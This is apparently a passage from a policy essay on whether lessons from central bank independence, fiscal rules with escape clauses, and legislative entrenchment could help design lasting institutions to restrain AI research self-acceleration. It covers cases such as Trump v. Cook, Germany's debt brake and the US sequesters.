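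Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson, Pablo Querubín and James Robinson (2008), in *When Does Policy Reform Work?*, followed countries before and after they reformed their central banks. They sorted the countries by how far courts, legislatures and other institutions limited the executive. Reform lowered inflation most where these limits were moderate. Where they were strong, policy was already fairly good, so reform had less to improve. Where they were weak, rulers ignored the new law. Zimbabwe, for example, made its central bank legally independent in 1995, when inflation was around 20%, and had one of the worst hyperinflations on record by 2008. The paper also found signs of a "seesaw", in which governments that lost control of monetary policy spent more instead. A government that could not overrule an AI agency might similarly find another way to help AI companies, such as subsidising their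 electricity.

Thomas Drechsel's *Estimating the Effects of Political Pressure on the Fed* (2024) uses archives to count personal contacts between presidents and Fed officials from 1933 to 2016. Contacts can be innocent, so Drechsel built his method around 1971, when tapes and diaries show President Nixon pressing the Fed's chair, Arthur Burns, to keep monetary policy loose before an election. He then estimated how the economy responds when contacts rise because of such pressure. Pressure half as strong as Nixon's, kept up for six months, raised the price level by roughly 7% to 8% over the following decade, with no lasting gain in output. The estimate relies heavily on one president and one decade, in which oil prices also drove inflation, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

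### Two rulings on one day

President Trump has put the Fed's independence to its hardest legal test. In August 2025 he tried to fire Lisa Cook, a member of its seven-seat Board of Governors, over allegations that she had made false statements in mortgage applications. Governors serve 14-year terms, and the president can remove them only "for cause". No president had tried to fire one before. Cook denied the allegations and called them a pretext for removing someone who would not cut rates, according to Khaleej Times' *US Supreme Court rejects Trump's unprecedented bid to fire Fed's Cook* (2026). That December the board moved to protect itself by reappointing the presidents of the Fed's regional banks, who help set interest rates, ahead of any change in its leadership, Ma (2025) reported in *The Fed just 'Trump-proofed' itself with a unanimous move*.

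On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled on Cook's case and that of Rebecca Slaughter, whom Trump had fired from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) without claiming cause. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), six justices held that Congress cannot protect FTC commissioners from dismissal, and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had allowed such protection. The FTC writes binding rules, enforces them through its own proceedings and sues companies in court. The majority regarded all of this as executive power, which belongs to the president, and thought independence from the president often just gives Congress more influence. Justice Sonia Sotomayor warned in dissent of "submission, instability, and even oppression", according to AP's *Supreme Court says Fed’s Cook can keep her job for now* (2026).

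In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the Supreme Court voted five to four to leave Cook in office because Trump had given her no proper notice of the charges and no chance to answer them. The majority also rejected the government's claim that courts cannot review a president's reasons for removing a governor. The reason has to meet a "substantial threshold", which depends on how serious the alleged misconduct is and how closely it relates to the job. Otherwise any mistake could serve as a pretext, and governors would think of that when they voted. But the justices did not decide whether Trump had good cause, and they left him free to try again to remove her.

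He did so in October, when he appointed a committee to investigate Cook and called a closed hearing at the White House for 5 November, two days after the midterm elections (The Straits Times' *Trump renews bid to fire Fed’s Cook with fresh White House inquiry*). The administration later set the hearing for 14 December (Talking Points Memo's *Fed Governor Lisa Cook Won’t Attend ‘Unfair Hearing’ in Surreal, SCOTUS-Caused Performance*, 2026). Cook's lawyer said that she had "no legal obligation" to attend and would not take part without changes to the procedure (CBS News' *Fed's Lisa Cook won't participate in White House hearing without changes*). Her lawsuit, including the question of whether Trump had cause to fire her, was still before a district court in early December.

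The Fed has meanwhile acted against the president's wishes. In September it raised interest rates for the first time in three years, under Kevin Warsh, the chair Trump chose, and investors expected another rise in December. Trump blamed the rate-setting committee, not Warsh. He has also admitted calling Warsh before rate decisions, the kind of contact that Drechsel counts. Warsh's predecessor, Jerome Powell, has stayed on as an ordinary governor, which denies Trump a seat to fill. The Fed's independence has held so far, but it has depended on one vote at the Supreme Court and on Powell's willingness to stay.

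### What an AI agency could copy

Congress could give an AI agency a fixed goal, such as keeping the speed-up of research at any company below a set multiple unless outside evaluators have approved its safeguards. The agency would choose the means. This would suit a legislature that does not know the right remedy, because the agency could replace measures that failed without changing the goal. Staggered terms, a separate budget and an override that requires a published order could also carry over from central banks.

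AI self-acceleration is harder to measure than inflation. Statisticians calculate inflation every month from tens of thousands of prices, and no single company controls the result. METR estimated Anthropic's speed-up at about two, with a range of 1.3 to 3. If inflation figures were proportionally as uncertain, a reading of 4% could mean anything from 2.6% to 6%, and the interest rate prescribed by the Taylor rule could be anything from 5.4% to 10.5%, rather than 7.5%. An agency could hardly tell whether it had met its goal, and critics could not hold it to account.

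Central banks also get many chances to correct themselves. The Fed normally sets rates eight times a year, usually in quarter-point steps, and can reverse a mistake about six weeks later. Inflation may take a year or more to respond, so feedback comes more slowly than the meetings do. At the pace Chan and colleagues calculate, an agency on the same timetable could meet about three times during the first doubling of software quality, but only once during the fifth. Some errors, such as letting a company release a dangerous model, would also be permanent. A short waiting period for new models is probably the nearest equivalent of a quarter-point step, because an agency could lengthen or end it quickly.

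There is also less agreement about the goal of AI policy than about the goal of monetary policy. Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, argued in *Unelected Power* (2018) that legislators should delegate to an independent agency only if they can state the goal clearly, society's preferences are fairly settled, and the agency would not have to make large choices about values. Most people dislike high inflation, and most economists think that it brings no lasting gain in jobs. But people disagree deeply about how much medical progress or military advantage to give up for a slower and safer acceleration. An agency making that decision would need a much clearer instruction from the legislature than any yet proposed. Posen's argument suggests a further weakness. Central banks can count on support from savers and lenders who lose money when inflation rises, while the best-organised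 interest group in AI policy wants the acceleration to continue.

In the United States, the law is now a more immediate obstacle. An agency that could write rules for AI companies, order pauses and impose fines would resemble the FTC much more than the Fed, so the president could dismiss its leaders at will. Giving the job to the Fed would probably not help. The majority in Cook's case declined to suggest that Congress could give the Fed new regulatory powers "attenuated from monetary policy", and Jones Day (2026) notes that it is still unclear how much executive power the Fed may hold while its governors keep their protection from dismissal.

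An unlawful promise of independence could backfire. When the Supreme Court has struck down officials' protection from removal, it has usually left the rest of the statute in force. If Congress gave an AI agency sweeping powers because it expected independent experts to hold them, the president could end up controlling those powers.

An American body that only measures and reports may still be able to operate independently. The ruling against Slaughter leaves open the status of bodies whose powers are "of an investigative and informative nature". Congress might therefore protect the independence of a certifier that publishes the pace of AI research, while leaving the power to issue orders to a secretary whom the president can fire. A court might treat the certifier differently if its findings automatically triggered a pause. Other countries have more freedom to design their agencies because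 the ruling does not bind them.

Protection from removal would be especially valuable in a fast-moving emergency. Cook was still voting on interest rates more than fifteen months after Trump tried to fire her. That is nearly as long as the tenfold speed-up in Chan and colleagues' calculation would take, so an agency head with the same protection could serve through most of it. By contrast, the Supreme Court let Trump keep Slaughter out of office while her case went on.

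## What happens to fiscal rules in a crisis

Governments have given central banks control over interest rates, but politicians still control taxes and spending. Many governments limit their own borrowing with a *fiscal rule*, a lasting numerical limit on a budget total such as the deficit (what the government borrows in a year), the debt (everything it still owes) or the growth of spending. *Fiscal Rules and Fiscal Councils* (Alonso, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025), a survey for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), counted 122 economies with at least one fiscal rule at the end of 2024, more than twice as many as in 2000.

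The temptation to break a fiscal rule is much like the temptation to let AI research accelerate. Extra spending brings benefits before the next election, while later governments bear much of the cost. Fiscal rules therefore provide a long record of how elected politicians act when a limit they set for themselves becomes politically difficult to keep.

### What an escape clause has to settle

Suppose an economy produces 1,000, and its government collects 400 and spends 420. The deficit of 20 is 2% of output, below a limit of 3%. A recession then cuts output to 940 and revenue to 370, while unemployment benefits push spending up to 430. The deficit is now 60, or 6.4% of output. To obey the limit, the government would have to raise taxes or cut spending by about 32 during the recession, which would probably deepen it.

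More than two-thirds of fiscal rules now have an escape clause for crises. A complete clause specifies who can suspend the rule, under what conditions and for how long, and how the government returns to the limit afterwards. Alonso and colleagues describe clauses that vary widely on these points. Azerbaijan requires a presidential decree that gives reasons. In Kenya and Mongolia, the government proposes a suspension and parliament has to approve it. Ireland and Panama also consider the opinion of a *fiscal council*, an independent watchdog. Austria allows a suspension to last one year, and Colombia allows two. Some clauses require a measurable event, such as a fall in growth of a certain size, but many leave it to judgement whether the conditions have been met.

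*Pandemic tests resilience and credibility of fiscal rules* (The Business Post, 2022) reports that nearly 40% of economies with fiscal rules used an escape clause during the pandemic, compared with 5% during the global financial crisis, when many rules had no such clause. In 2020 the clauses worked as intended, letting governments spend heavily on relief without breaking their own laws.

Returning to the limits was harder. Alonso and colleagues count 52 suspensions in force in 2020, 36 in 2023 and 10 in 2024. Iceland suspended its rule after an airline went bankrupt, then extended the suspension through 2025 because of the pandemic. The eight members of the West African Economic and Monetary Union suspended their common rules in April 2020. The agreement containing the rules later expired, and the members have not formally reinstated it.

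In *Fiscal Guardrails against Rising Debt and Looming Spending Pressures*, Acalin, Alonso and colleagues (2025) report that four years after the pandemic, about 40% of advanced economies and 60% of other economies still had deficits above their limits, typically by 2% to 2.5% of gross domestic product (GDP). They blame escape clauses with no end date, which governments often extended for three or four years, after the shock had passed.

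### Europe's 3% limit

The Maastricht Treaty of 1992 limited EU members' deficits to 3% of GDP and their debt to 60%. The Stability and Growth Pact of 1997, which Germany had pushed for hardest, added deadlines and fines. But the EU's finance ministers had to vote for any fine, and the Pact limited their own budgets too.

By 2003 both Germany and France had run deficits above 3% of GDP for two years. In November the European Commission, the EU's executive, asked EU finance ministers to move both cases to the last stage before sanctions. Germany and France could not vote on their own cases, but they could vote on each other's. The ministers put both cases on hold. The European Court of Justice annulled that decision the following July but could not make the ministers impose a sanction. In 2005 governments rewrote the Pact to allow longer deadlines and more justifications for a breach.

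After the euro debt crisis, the EU reversed the default. From 2011, a fine recommended by the Commission would take effect unless a large majority of governments voted against it. This made it much harder for ministers to protect each other, but a fine still depended on the Commission recommending it. In 2016, the Commission recommended a fine of zero for Spain and Portugal, which had missed their targets. That year its president, Jean-Claude Juncker, said it had given France leeway "because it is France". No government had paid a fine for an excessive deficit by the time the EU next rewrote the rules. A reversed default on an AI pause could fail in the same way if someone, such as a certifier, had discretion over whether to trigger it.

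The Pact's general escape clause, also from 2011, applies in a severe downturn across the euro area or the whole EU. The Commission and the ministers activated it in March 2020. EU output had returned to its pre-pandemic level by about the end of 2021, but the clause stayed in force until the end of 2023, partly because of the war in Ukraine. Nearly every government benefited, so none had much political reason to object to extending it.

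A new version of the Pact took effect in April 2024. It kept the 3% and 60% limits but lets countries return to them more slowly. Under the definitions in the European Fiscal Board's *Compliance Tracker*, a country with debt of 140% of GDP previously had to reduce it by an average of 4 percentage points a year. Since 2025, 1 point a year has been enough. Each country now follows a spending path for four years, or for seven if it promises reforms and investment.

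The new rules also let a single country apply for its own escape clause if exceptional circumstances outside its control have a major effect on its budget. In March 2025 the Commission invited governments to use this clause for defence, allowing extra spending of up to 1.5% of GDP a year until 2028. The ministers approved it for fifteen countries in July and for Germany in October. By then Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine was three years old, and governments were planning their extra spending years ahead. So the clause worked more like an exemption for a purpose that most governments supported than like an emergency provision.

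Even with this extra room, only just over a quarter of the national watchdogs surveyed for the EU IFI Network's *European Fiscal Monitor* (2026) thought their country was likely to comply fully with its 2026 spending target.

### Germany's debt brake

Germany put a much stricter limit into its constitution in 2009. From 2016 the federal government could run a deficit, adjusted for the business cycle, of at most 0.35% of GDP, or about €15 billion a year at today's output. The sixteen states could run none from 2020.

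The escape clause in Germany's debt brake covers natural disasters and unusual emergencies that are outside the state's control and seriously strain its finances. A majority of all members of the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, must vote to suspend the brake and adopt a plan to repay the debt. A governing coalition usually has that majority, so how well the clause limits its borrowing depends largely on whether anyone checks that the emergency qualifies.

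The Bundestag suspended the debt brake for 2020, 2021 and 2022. The government did not need all the borrowing that parliament had authorised for the pandemic in 2021. In early 2022, after the budget year had ended, a new coalition of Social Democrats, Greens and Free Democrats amended the 2021 budget to move €60 billion of unused borrowing rights into a climate fund, which could spend the money in later years.

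Members of the opposition Christian Democrats and their Bavarian allies challenged the transfer, and on 15 November 2023 the Federal Constitutional Court declared it void. The court found that the government had not adequately explained how climate projects would help to overcome the pandemic emergency. It also ruled that the government could not declare an emergency in one year and use the borrowing in later years, and that it had changed the 2021 budget too late.

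The ruling forced the government to freeze new spending commitments. In December 2023 the Bundestag suspended the debt brake for that year as well. A year later Chancellor Olaf Scholz wanted another suspension to pay for the consequences of the war in Ukraine. Finance Minister Christian Lindner refused, Scholz dismissed him, and the coalition collapsed.

Friedrich Merz, whose Christian Democrats had won the court case, campaigned on keeping the debt brake. He won the election in February 2025 and within weeks, amid doubts about American military protection, agreed with the Social Democrats and Greens to amend the constitution. The amendment exempts defence spending above 1% of GDP from the limit, creates a €500 billion fund for infrastructure and climate projects over twelve years, and lets the states together borrow 0.35% of GDP a year. These parties passed it in the outgoing Bundestag in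 March because they would lose their two-thirds majority once the new members took their seats.

With these exceptions, the federal government planned to borrow more than €180 billion in 2026, or about 4% of GDP. Germany's Council of Economic Experts, which advises the government, warned in November 2025 that too much of the new fund would pay for things the ordinary budget would otherwise have covered. A government commission began work on a permanent reform in September 2025. Any further amendment would need some votes from the far right or the far left, because Merz's coalition and the Greens are together a few seats short of two-thirds.

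The brake stopped a government from quietly diverting €60 billion, but a larger majority could still openly borrow more than eight times as much. Its defenders could call this a success, because the change needed votes from both main parties and voters could see what it was.

### Switzerland keeps count

*Do Fiscal Rules Cause Better Fiscal Balances?* (Caselli and Reynaud, 2019) notes that Germany modelled its debt brake on Switzerland's. Swiss voters approved theirs in December 2001 with 85% in favour, and it has applied since the 2003 budget. It limits federal spending to expected revenue multiplied by a factor for the business cycle. If output is 2% below trend, the factor is 1.02, so a government that expects 80 billion francs in revenue can spend 81.6 billion. When output is above trend, the government has to run a surplus.

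The government also records every deviation from budgeted spending in a notional account. According to Acalin and colleagues, if the account's deficit exceeds 6% of annual spending, the government must use its next three budgets to get back within the limit. A second account records emergency spending, which the government normally has to pay off within six years.

| | EU general escape clause | Germany | Switzerland |
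|---|---|---|---|
| Who suspends the limit | Finance ministers, on the Commission's recommendation | A majority of all members of the Bundestag | A majority of all members of each chamber |
| What they must find | A severe downturn in the euro area or the EU | A natural disaster or unusual emergency outside the state's control | Exceptional circumstances outside the government's control |
| For how long | One year at a time since 2024 | One budget year | The budget that contains the emergency spending |
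| The way back | A return to the country's spending path, without repayment | A repayment plan with an "appropriate" deadline | Repayment within six years |

Swiss federal debt fell from about 130 billion francs in 2005 to less than 100 billion in 2019. The pandemic then left a shortfall of more than 20 billion francs in the emergency account. Parliament decided that six years was too short to repay it and extended the deadline to 2035, so the Swiss also relaxed their rule under pressure. But the shortfall stayed in the account, and a later parliament would have to vote openly to extend the deadline again or cancel the repayment. In June 2024 the upper chamber rejected a plan for a 15 billion franc fund for the army and Ukraine that would have been exempt from the debt brake. Germany had amended its constitution two years earlier to create a similar fund for its armed forces.

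Design is only part of the explanation. Switzerland also had little debt when the pandemic began. Its voters had backed the debt brake by a huge margin, so they might have elected frugal parliaments without it.

### Automatic cuts in the United States

A deficit limit applies in ordinary years, and a crisis is the reason to lift it. An AI trigger would instead lie unused for years and then impose painful measures all at once. Three American budget laws worked this way.

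The first, the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act of 1985, set deficit targets that fell each year and reached zero in 1991. If the forecast deficit was more than $10 billion above the target, the government had to make a *sequester*, a cut of the same percentage across most programmes. Defence bore half of the cuts, and Social Security was exempt. The act's Senate sponsors hoped that the threat would push Congress to find better savings itself.

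A sequester of $11.7 billion took effect in March 1986. That July the Supreme Court struck down the role of the official who certified the cuts, in *Bowsher v. Synar*, and in 1987 Congress gave the job to the president's budget office. The same 1987 law postponed the deadline for a balanced budget to 1993. The deficit targets were also easy to evade because they applied to a forecast rather than the actual deficit, so an optimistic growth assumption could meet them on paper. In 1989 Congress made the coming year's deficit look almost $3 billion smaller by moving a military payday from 1 October to the last days of September, which fell in the previous budget year.

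By the autumn of 1990 the deficit forecast was so far above the target that the law would have cut the affected programmes by about a third. Congress replaced the law with a system based on spending caps. The 1990 deficit was $221 billion, against a target of $100 billion.

In 1998 Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans, began using a formula called the *sustainable growth rate*. It automatically cut doctors' fees if total spending on their services grew faster than a target linked to the economy. Fees fell by about 5% in 2002. Doctors protested, and some threatened to stop seeing Medicare patients. Congress then overrode the formula 17 times between 2003 and 2014. Because the target was cumulative, each postponement generally made the next scheduled cut larger, and by 2015 it had reached 21%.

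Hardly anyone expected Congress to allow such a cut, but official budget forecasters had to assume that it would. Abolishing the formula therefore appeared to cost around $140 billion over ten years, while a short postponement appeared to cost little. Congress finally repealed the formula in April 2015 by large majorities in both chambers.

The third law did take full effect. In August 2011 Congress told a bipartisan committee to find at least $1.2 trillion in savings over ten years, with automatic cuts, known as the sequester, if it failed. The cuts were to be split equally between defence, which Republicans wanted to protect, and domestic programmes, which mattered more to Democrats. The committee failed anyway. Congress delayed the sequester by two months, and it began on 1 March 2013 with cuts of $85 billion for that year.

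Nearly everyone disliked the automatic cuts, but the parties could not agree on a replacement. Republicans refused to raise taxes, and President Obama refused to replace the whole amount with other spending cuts. The automatic cuts needed no further vote, so they stayed in place while the parties disagreed. When cuts to air traffic control began to delay flights, Congress made an exception within days. Later deals raised the spending limits for every year from 2014 to 2021.

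| Scheduled cut | Size | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Sequester of 1986 | 4% to 5% of affected programmes | Took effect |
| Doctors' fees, 2002 | About 5% | Took effect |
| Sequester of 2013 | 5% to 8% of most affected agency budgets | Took effect after two months |
| Sequester for the 1991 budget | About a third of affected programmes | Congress replaced the law |
| Doctors' fees, 2015 | 21% | Congress repealed the formula |

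Congress let several cuts of around 5% take effect, but never one of 20% or more. It also cancelled some smaller cuts, including several of less than 5% in doctors' fees. Those cuts hit a single well-organised profession, whereas the 2013 sequester spread its losses over hundreds of programmes whose supporters wanted different remedies. An AI pause would resemble the cuts in doctors' fees, since a handful of companies would bear most of the immediate cost and would all want the same thing. A trigger would still be more likely to take effect if it began with a moderate restriction rather than a complete halt.

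### How often governments comply

The European Fiscal Board advises the European Commission, and its secretariat tracks whether EU countries stay within the Pact's numerical limits, regardless of any exceptions the law allows. It checks four rules, on the deficit, debt, spending growth and the deficit adjusted for the business cycle. Between 1998 and 2021, countries complied in just over half of all cases. The limits did least to restrain borrowing in heavily indebted countries. Those with average debt above 90% of GDP complied in only a third of cases, while those below 60% complied in two-thirds. Belu Manescu, Bova and colleagues find the same pattern for national rules in *Do National Fiscal Rules Support Numerical Compliance with EU Fiscal Rules?*

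After 2011 the Commission accepted deviations of up to 0.5% of GDP from two of the rules. The tracker shows that over the following years, the average shortfall among countries that broke those rules moved towards 0.5%. Governments had apparently started to treat this margin as part of their allowance. If an AI law excused small breaches of a limit, companies would probably plan for the limit plus the margin.

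Compliance with fiscal rules averages about 60% worldwide, according to Acalin and colleagues. The pandemic explains only part of the noncompliance. Alonso and colleagues report that around 20% of advanced economies and 40% of emerging ones exceeded their deficit limits between 2009 and 2019. About 60% of advanced economies were above their debt limits, although some of those limits did not apply until later.

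A fiscal rule can restrain a government even when the government breaks it. A country with a 3% deficit limit that runs a 4% deficit might have run a 6% deficit without the rule. Gaspar and Amaglobeli conclude in *Fiscal Rules* that rules influenced governments on average, even though breaches were common. To measure that influence, economists have to estimate what the same government would have done without the rule.

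Governments that already want to borrow less may be more likely to adopt fiscal rules, so a simple comparison cannot show whether the rules themselves improve budgets. Caselli and Reynaud compared 142 countries from 1985 to 2015. Countries with a fiscal rule had budget balances that were better by about 0.8% of GDP than those without, after allowing for growth, debt and past deficits. They then looked for a reason to adopt a rule that was unrelated to a government's own attitude to borrowing, and chose its neighbours' rules. Each neighbour with a rule made a country about 10% more likely to have one, perhaps through imitation or pressure.

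When Caselli and Reynaud used only the differences in countries' fiscal rules that could be predicted from their neighbours' rules, the estimated benefit was similar in size but too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The method assumes that neighbours' rules affect a country's budget only by leading it to adopt a rule. This assumption would be wrong if, for example, a neighbour's spending cuts also reduced trade. Caselli and Reynaud added controls for trade and regional growth, and the result hardly changed.

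The result was clearer for the quality of rules, measured by an index that gives credit for features such as a legal basis, independent monitoring, flexibility and a procedure for correcting breaches. Moving from a relatively weak rule to a relatively strong one improved the budget balance by 0.64% of GDP. But the effect was no longer statistically significant without European countries, which have most of the strong rules.

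*Do Fiscal Rules Constrain Fiscal Policy?* (Heinemann, Moessinger and Yeter, 2018) combined the results of 30 studies. Taken together, the studies suggest that rules restrain governments, but the evidence is much weaker after accounting for prudent governments choosing rules and for the tendency of striking results to get published. Their 2016 working paper found that journal articles were more likely than working papers to report significant effects.

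Some of the most favourable evidence concerns rules that prescribe a correction. Slovakia's rule, for example, freezes public-sector wages once debt passes a set threshold and requires further cuts at a higher one. Acalin and colleagues studied six countries with such mechanisms, comparing each with a weighted average of other countries whose borrowing costs had previously moved in the same way. The six countries' borrowing costs were about 0.3 percentage points lower than those of their comparison groups six months after adoption, and 0.75 points lower after a year. Lenders evidently expected the mechanisms to matter, but the comparison does not show that governments carried out the corrections.

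Europe tried to spread correction mechanisms through the Fiscal Compact, which 22 countries signed in 2012. *Enforcement of EU Fiscal Rules* (Larch, Jankovics and Busse) finds that compliance was better where the mechanism was better designed, but also where government was more efficient. A capable government may be good at both designing a mechanism and controlling its budget. The 2024 reform of EU fiscal rules in effect ended the Compact.

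### Suspended, rewritten, evaded or ignored

A government that no longer wants to obey its fiscal rule has several ways out, and they do different amounts of damage:

| What the government does | Examples | What is left of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Suspends it lawfully | Germany in 2020; the EU from 2020 to 2023 | All of it, if the suspension ends |
| Rewrites it | The Pact in 2005 and 2024; Germany in 2025; the American targets in 1987 | A looser limit that may be easier to keep |
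| Evades it by accounting | The American military payday; Germany's €60 billion transfer | The number on paper, which no longer describes the budget |
| Ignores it | France and Germany in 2003 | The text, with little reason for anyone to fear it |

More than two-thirds of countries with fiscal rules changed them between 2020 and 2024, and nearly half loosened their targets, according to Alonso and colleagues. This may be sensible after a large shock. But Acalin and colleagues find that the changes have often not improved compliance, so governments will not necessarily respect a looser limit.

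Evading a fiscal rule is harder to detect than openly breaking it. In October 2009 a new Greek government announced that the year's deficit would be more than 12% of GDP, although its predecessor had reported less than 4%. The final figure was above 15%. Gordo, in *The Implementation of the Revamped European Fiscal Rules*, describes a less dramatic method, in which governments exploited differences between their national rules and the EU's. Governments managed to manipulate budget statistics even though these have common definitions and independent auditors, which companies' counts of automated research lack.

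The fiscal rules that restrained governments in a crisis shared some features. Someone outside the government could enforce the German brake, and the opposition had a reason to request enforcement. In the EU in 2003, by contrast, governments judged each other's cases knowing they might be judged next. The Swiss brake survived a change to its repayment deadline because the debt stayed on the books. The sequester of 2013 took effect because it needed no further vote and its opponents could not agree on an alternative. None of these features is enough by itself. For example, Medicare's formula also needed no further vote, but Congress overrode it.

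The Swiss method of repayment would work badly for AI. A government that overspends by 10 billion francs can later run surpluses of 10 billion and return its debt to where it started. If it suspends a limit on AI research for six months, a longer pause afterwards cannot remove what companies learned during the suspension. A short time limit on each suspension would therefore matter more in an AI law than a plan to make up for it later. The pandemic suggests that governments will ask for extensions long after the original reason has gone.

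## Whether a legislature can bind its successors

Congress replaced its deficit targets and repealed the formula for doctors' fees by ordinary votes, and nothing in either law could have prevented this. Lawyers in Britain and the United States have long held that no legislature can bind the next one. If they are right, a statute that fixes the response to AI self-acceleration lasts only until a later majority chooses to repeal it. Making it last longer would require some other form of protection.

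### A park dedicated for ever

In Britain, the rule that a parliament cannot bind its successors follows from parliamentary sovereignty, the doctrine that no law ranks above an Act of Parliament. William Blackstone reasoned in the 1760s that a parliament able to bind a later one would be its superior, and that a sovereign has no superior. If two Acts conflict, courts therefore apply the later one. For example, Parliament limited each parliament to three years in 1694, but a later parliament extended the limit to seven years in 1716 and applied the extension to itself.

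The United States has a constitution that ranks above Congress, but its courts apply much the same rule between one Congress and another. The Supreme Court did so in *Reichelderfer v. Quinn* (1932). In 1890 Congress "perpetually dedicated" land in Washington as Rock Creek Park, and the government charged nearby landowners for the benefit. A later Congress ordered a fire station built there. The landowners sued, but the Court held that the dedication expressed the will of a particular Congress, which "does not impose itself upon those to follow". They could neither stop the building nor claim compensation. A company that had planned its business around an AI trigger would probably have no better claim if Congress repealed it.

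### The case for letting legislatures bind each other

Posner and Vermeule (2002) argued in *Legislative Entrenchment* that Congress should be able to bind its successors. Their example is a statute that bans bicycles from a park and requires a two-thirds majority to lift the ban. A simple majority could still repeal the two-thirds requirement and then the ban, but the drafters can prevent this by also requiring a two-thirds majority to repeal the requirement. Eight years later, Posner and Vermeule argued that law does little to constrain a president.

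The traditional argument against such a statute runs roughly as follows:

1. Every legislature has an equal power to make law.
2. A statute that later legislatures could not repeal would leave them with less power than the one that passed it.
3. Only the constitution can take power away from a legislature.
4. An ordinary statute therefore cannot entrench itself.

Posner and Vermeule reply that legislatures would still be equal if each of them could bind those that followed. Earlier legislatures always have more influence, since fewer laws exist when they act. No one objects when Congress gives a law an expiry date, although this prevents a later Congress from keeping the law by doing nothing. They also deny that only the constitution can bind a legislature. An entrenched statute would still rank below the Constitution, which does not mention such statutes, and a constitutional amendment could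 overturn the statute.

They then compare the bicycle statute with one that replaces the park's smooth paths with gravel. A later majority that wants bicycles back may lack the two-thirds vote needed to repeal the first statute, or may be unwilling to pay for new paths after the second. In both cases, an earlier majority has made it too hard for the later one to get what it wants. They ask why Congress may lay gravel but may not entrench a law.

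Roberts and Chemerinsky (2003), in *Entrenchment of Ordinary Legislation*, defend the traditional rule and treat the difficulty of changing a policy as different in kind from a legal bar. The distinction seems fair, since a majority that badly wants bicycles can pay for new paths, but a simple majority cannot repeal the entrenched ban however much it wants to.

Rappaport and McGinnis (2003), in *Symmetric Entrenchment*, argue that the framers of the Constitution took the rule against entrenchment from English practice, and that entrenchment would let Congress in effect pass constitutional amendments by majority vote. Both sides cite James Madison. Posner and Vermeule point to a letter in which he listed irrevocable laws as a separate category, while Rappaport and McGinnis point to other early remarks against such laws.

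Sterk (2003) raises the most practical objection in *Retrenchment on Entrenchment*, which is that Posner and Vermeule never settle whether courts should enforce an entrenched law. They say only that a later Congress would act illegally by passing a contrary statute. But if no court would strike down the later statute, officials and companies would follow it.

Doran (2018), in *Legislative Entrenchment and Federal Fiscal Policy*, thinks the question hardly arises in the United States. The Constitution lets each chamber determine its own rules, so if a later Congress decides that it has validly repealed a law, no one else can overrule it. He calls a law that strictly binds a later majority *hard entrenchment*, and doubts that any federal statute can achieve it. *Soft entrenchment*, which makes change harder without preventing it, is common. For example, three later Congresses loosened the spending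 caps of 2011. An American AI trigger could have soft entrenchment but probably not hard entrenchment.

### Rules about how to change a law

A legislature may have more success prescribing how a law must be repealed than forbidding its repeal. Lawyers call this a *manner-and-form* requirement. In 1929 a conservative government in New South Wales feared that Labor would abolish the upper house of the state's parliament. It passed a law requiring a referendum to abolish the chamber or to repeal the referendum requirement itself. Labor won the next election, and both houses passed bills to remove the requirement and the chamber without a referendum. In *Attorney-General for New South Wales v Trethowan*, the Australian High Court blocked the bills, and the Privy Council in London agreed in 1932. A later government held a referendum in 1961, and the voters kept the chamber.

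That lock held for three decades, but it depended on a British statute of 1865 that New South Wales could not repeal. The statute required colonial parliaments to follow whatever "manner and form" the existing law laid down. The parliament in London is not subject to any such statute.

Some British judges have suggested that Parliament might be able to bind itself. In *Jackson v Attorney General* (2005), the judges upheld a ban on hunting with dogs that the House of Commons had passed without the consent of the House of Lords, using a procedure set out in Acts of 1911 and 1949. Baroness Hale remarked that if Parliament can make legislating easier by dispensing with the Lords' consent, it may also be able to make it harder by requiring a referendum or a special majority. Lord Steyn took a similar view, but Lord Hope repeated the traditional rule that no Act can entrench itself. None of these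 remarks decided the case, so later courts do not have to follow them.

Britain's own two-thirds requirement did not last long. The Fixed-term Parliaments Act of 2011 set elections five years apart. An early election needed the support of two-thirds of all members, or 434 out of 650, unless it followed a vote of no confidence. In the autumn of 2019 Boris Johnson asked for one three times and never got more than 299 votes. On 29 October his government instead introduced a one-off bill setting an election for 12 December regardless of the 2011 Act. The bill needed only a simple majority and became law two days later.

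The bill passed the Commons by 438 votes to 20 because Labour had changed its mind, so Johnson could perhaps have met the two-thirds requirement by then. But Labour had opposed him the day before, when other opposition parties were already willing to support a bill that could pass without Labour's votes. The two-thirds requirement therefore gave Labour much less power than it appeared to. The drafters of the requirement had not tried to stop an ordinary Act from overriding it, and Parliament repealed it altogether in 2022. A British AI law that required two-thirds of the Commons to end a pause would have the same weakness unless it also protected that requirement, and even then nobody knows whether the courts would enforce it.

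### Indirect locks

A legislature that cannot forbid repeal can still make it slow or difficult. The strongest means is a constitutional amendment, which in the United States needs the approval of two-thirds of each chamber of Congress and three-quarters of the states. Prohibition of alcohol entered the Constitution in 1919 with overwhelming support, but after opinion turned, Congress proposed its repeal and the states ratified it in less than ten months in 1933. German parties loosened their constitutional debt brake within weeks of an election. Thirteen states can block an amendment. This makes repeal hard, but it makes adopting the commitment just as hard.

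*Supermajority procedures* inside a legislature are easier to set up and to remove. Most bills in the US Senate need 60 of 100 votes to end debate, and the Senate's rules protect this threshold against change by a simple majority. In 2002 Posner and Vermeule called this a classic entrenchment that later Senates had obeyed. In November 2013, 52 senators voted to let a simple majority end debate on most nominations, and in 2017 another majority did the same for Supreme Court nominees. Both majorities left the text of the rule unchanged and voted that it should work differently, as one would expect from Doran's argument.

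Both votes left the 60-vote threshold for ordinary bills in place, but Congress can pass certain budget bills by simple majority. In 2017 it used one to cut the penalty for not having health insurance to zero but left the requirement to have insurance in the law. A future majority might similarly use a budget bill to remove the fines from an AI statute.

The government can also sign contracts that make a change of policy costly. In the 1980s, regulators persuaded healthy savings institutions to take over failing ones by promising decades of favourable treatment of their capital. Congress ended that treatment in 1989, and some of the institutions no longer met their capital requirements. Congress was free to change the law, but the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Winstar* (1996) that the government had to pay damages for breaking its promises.

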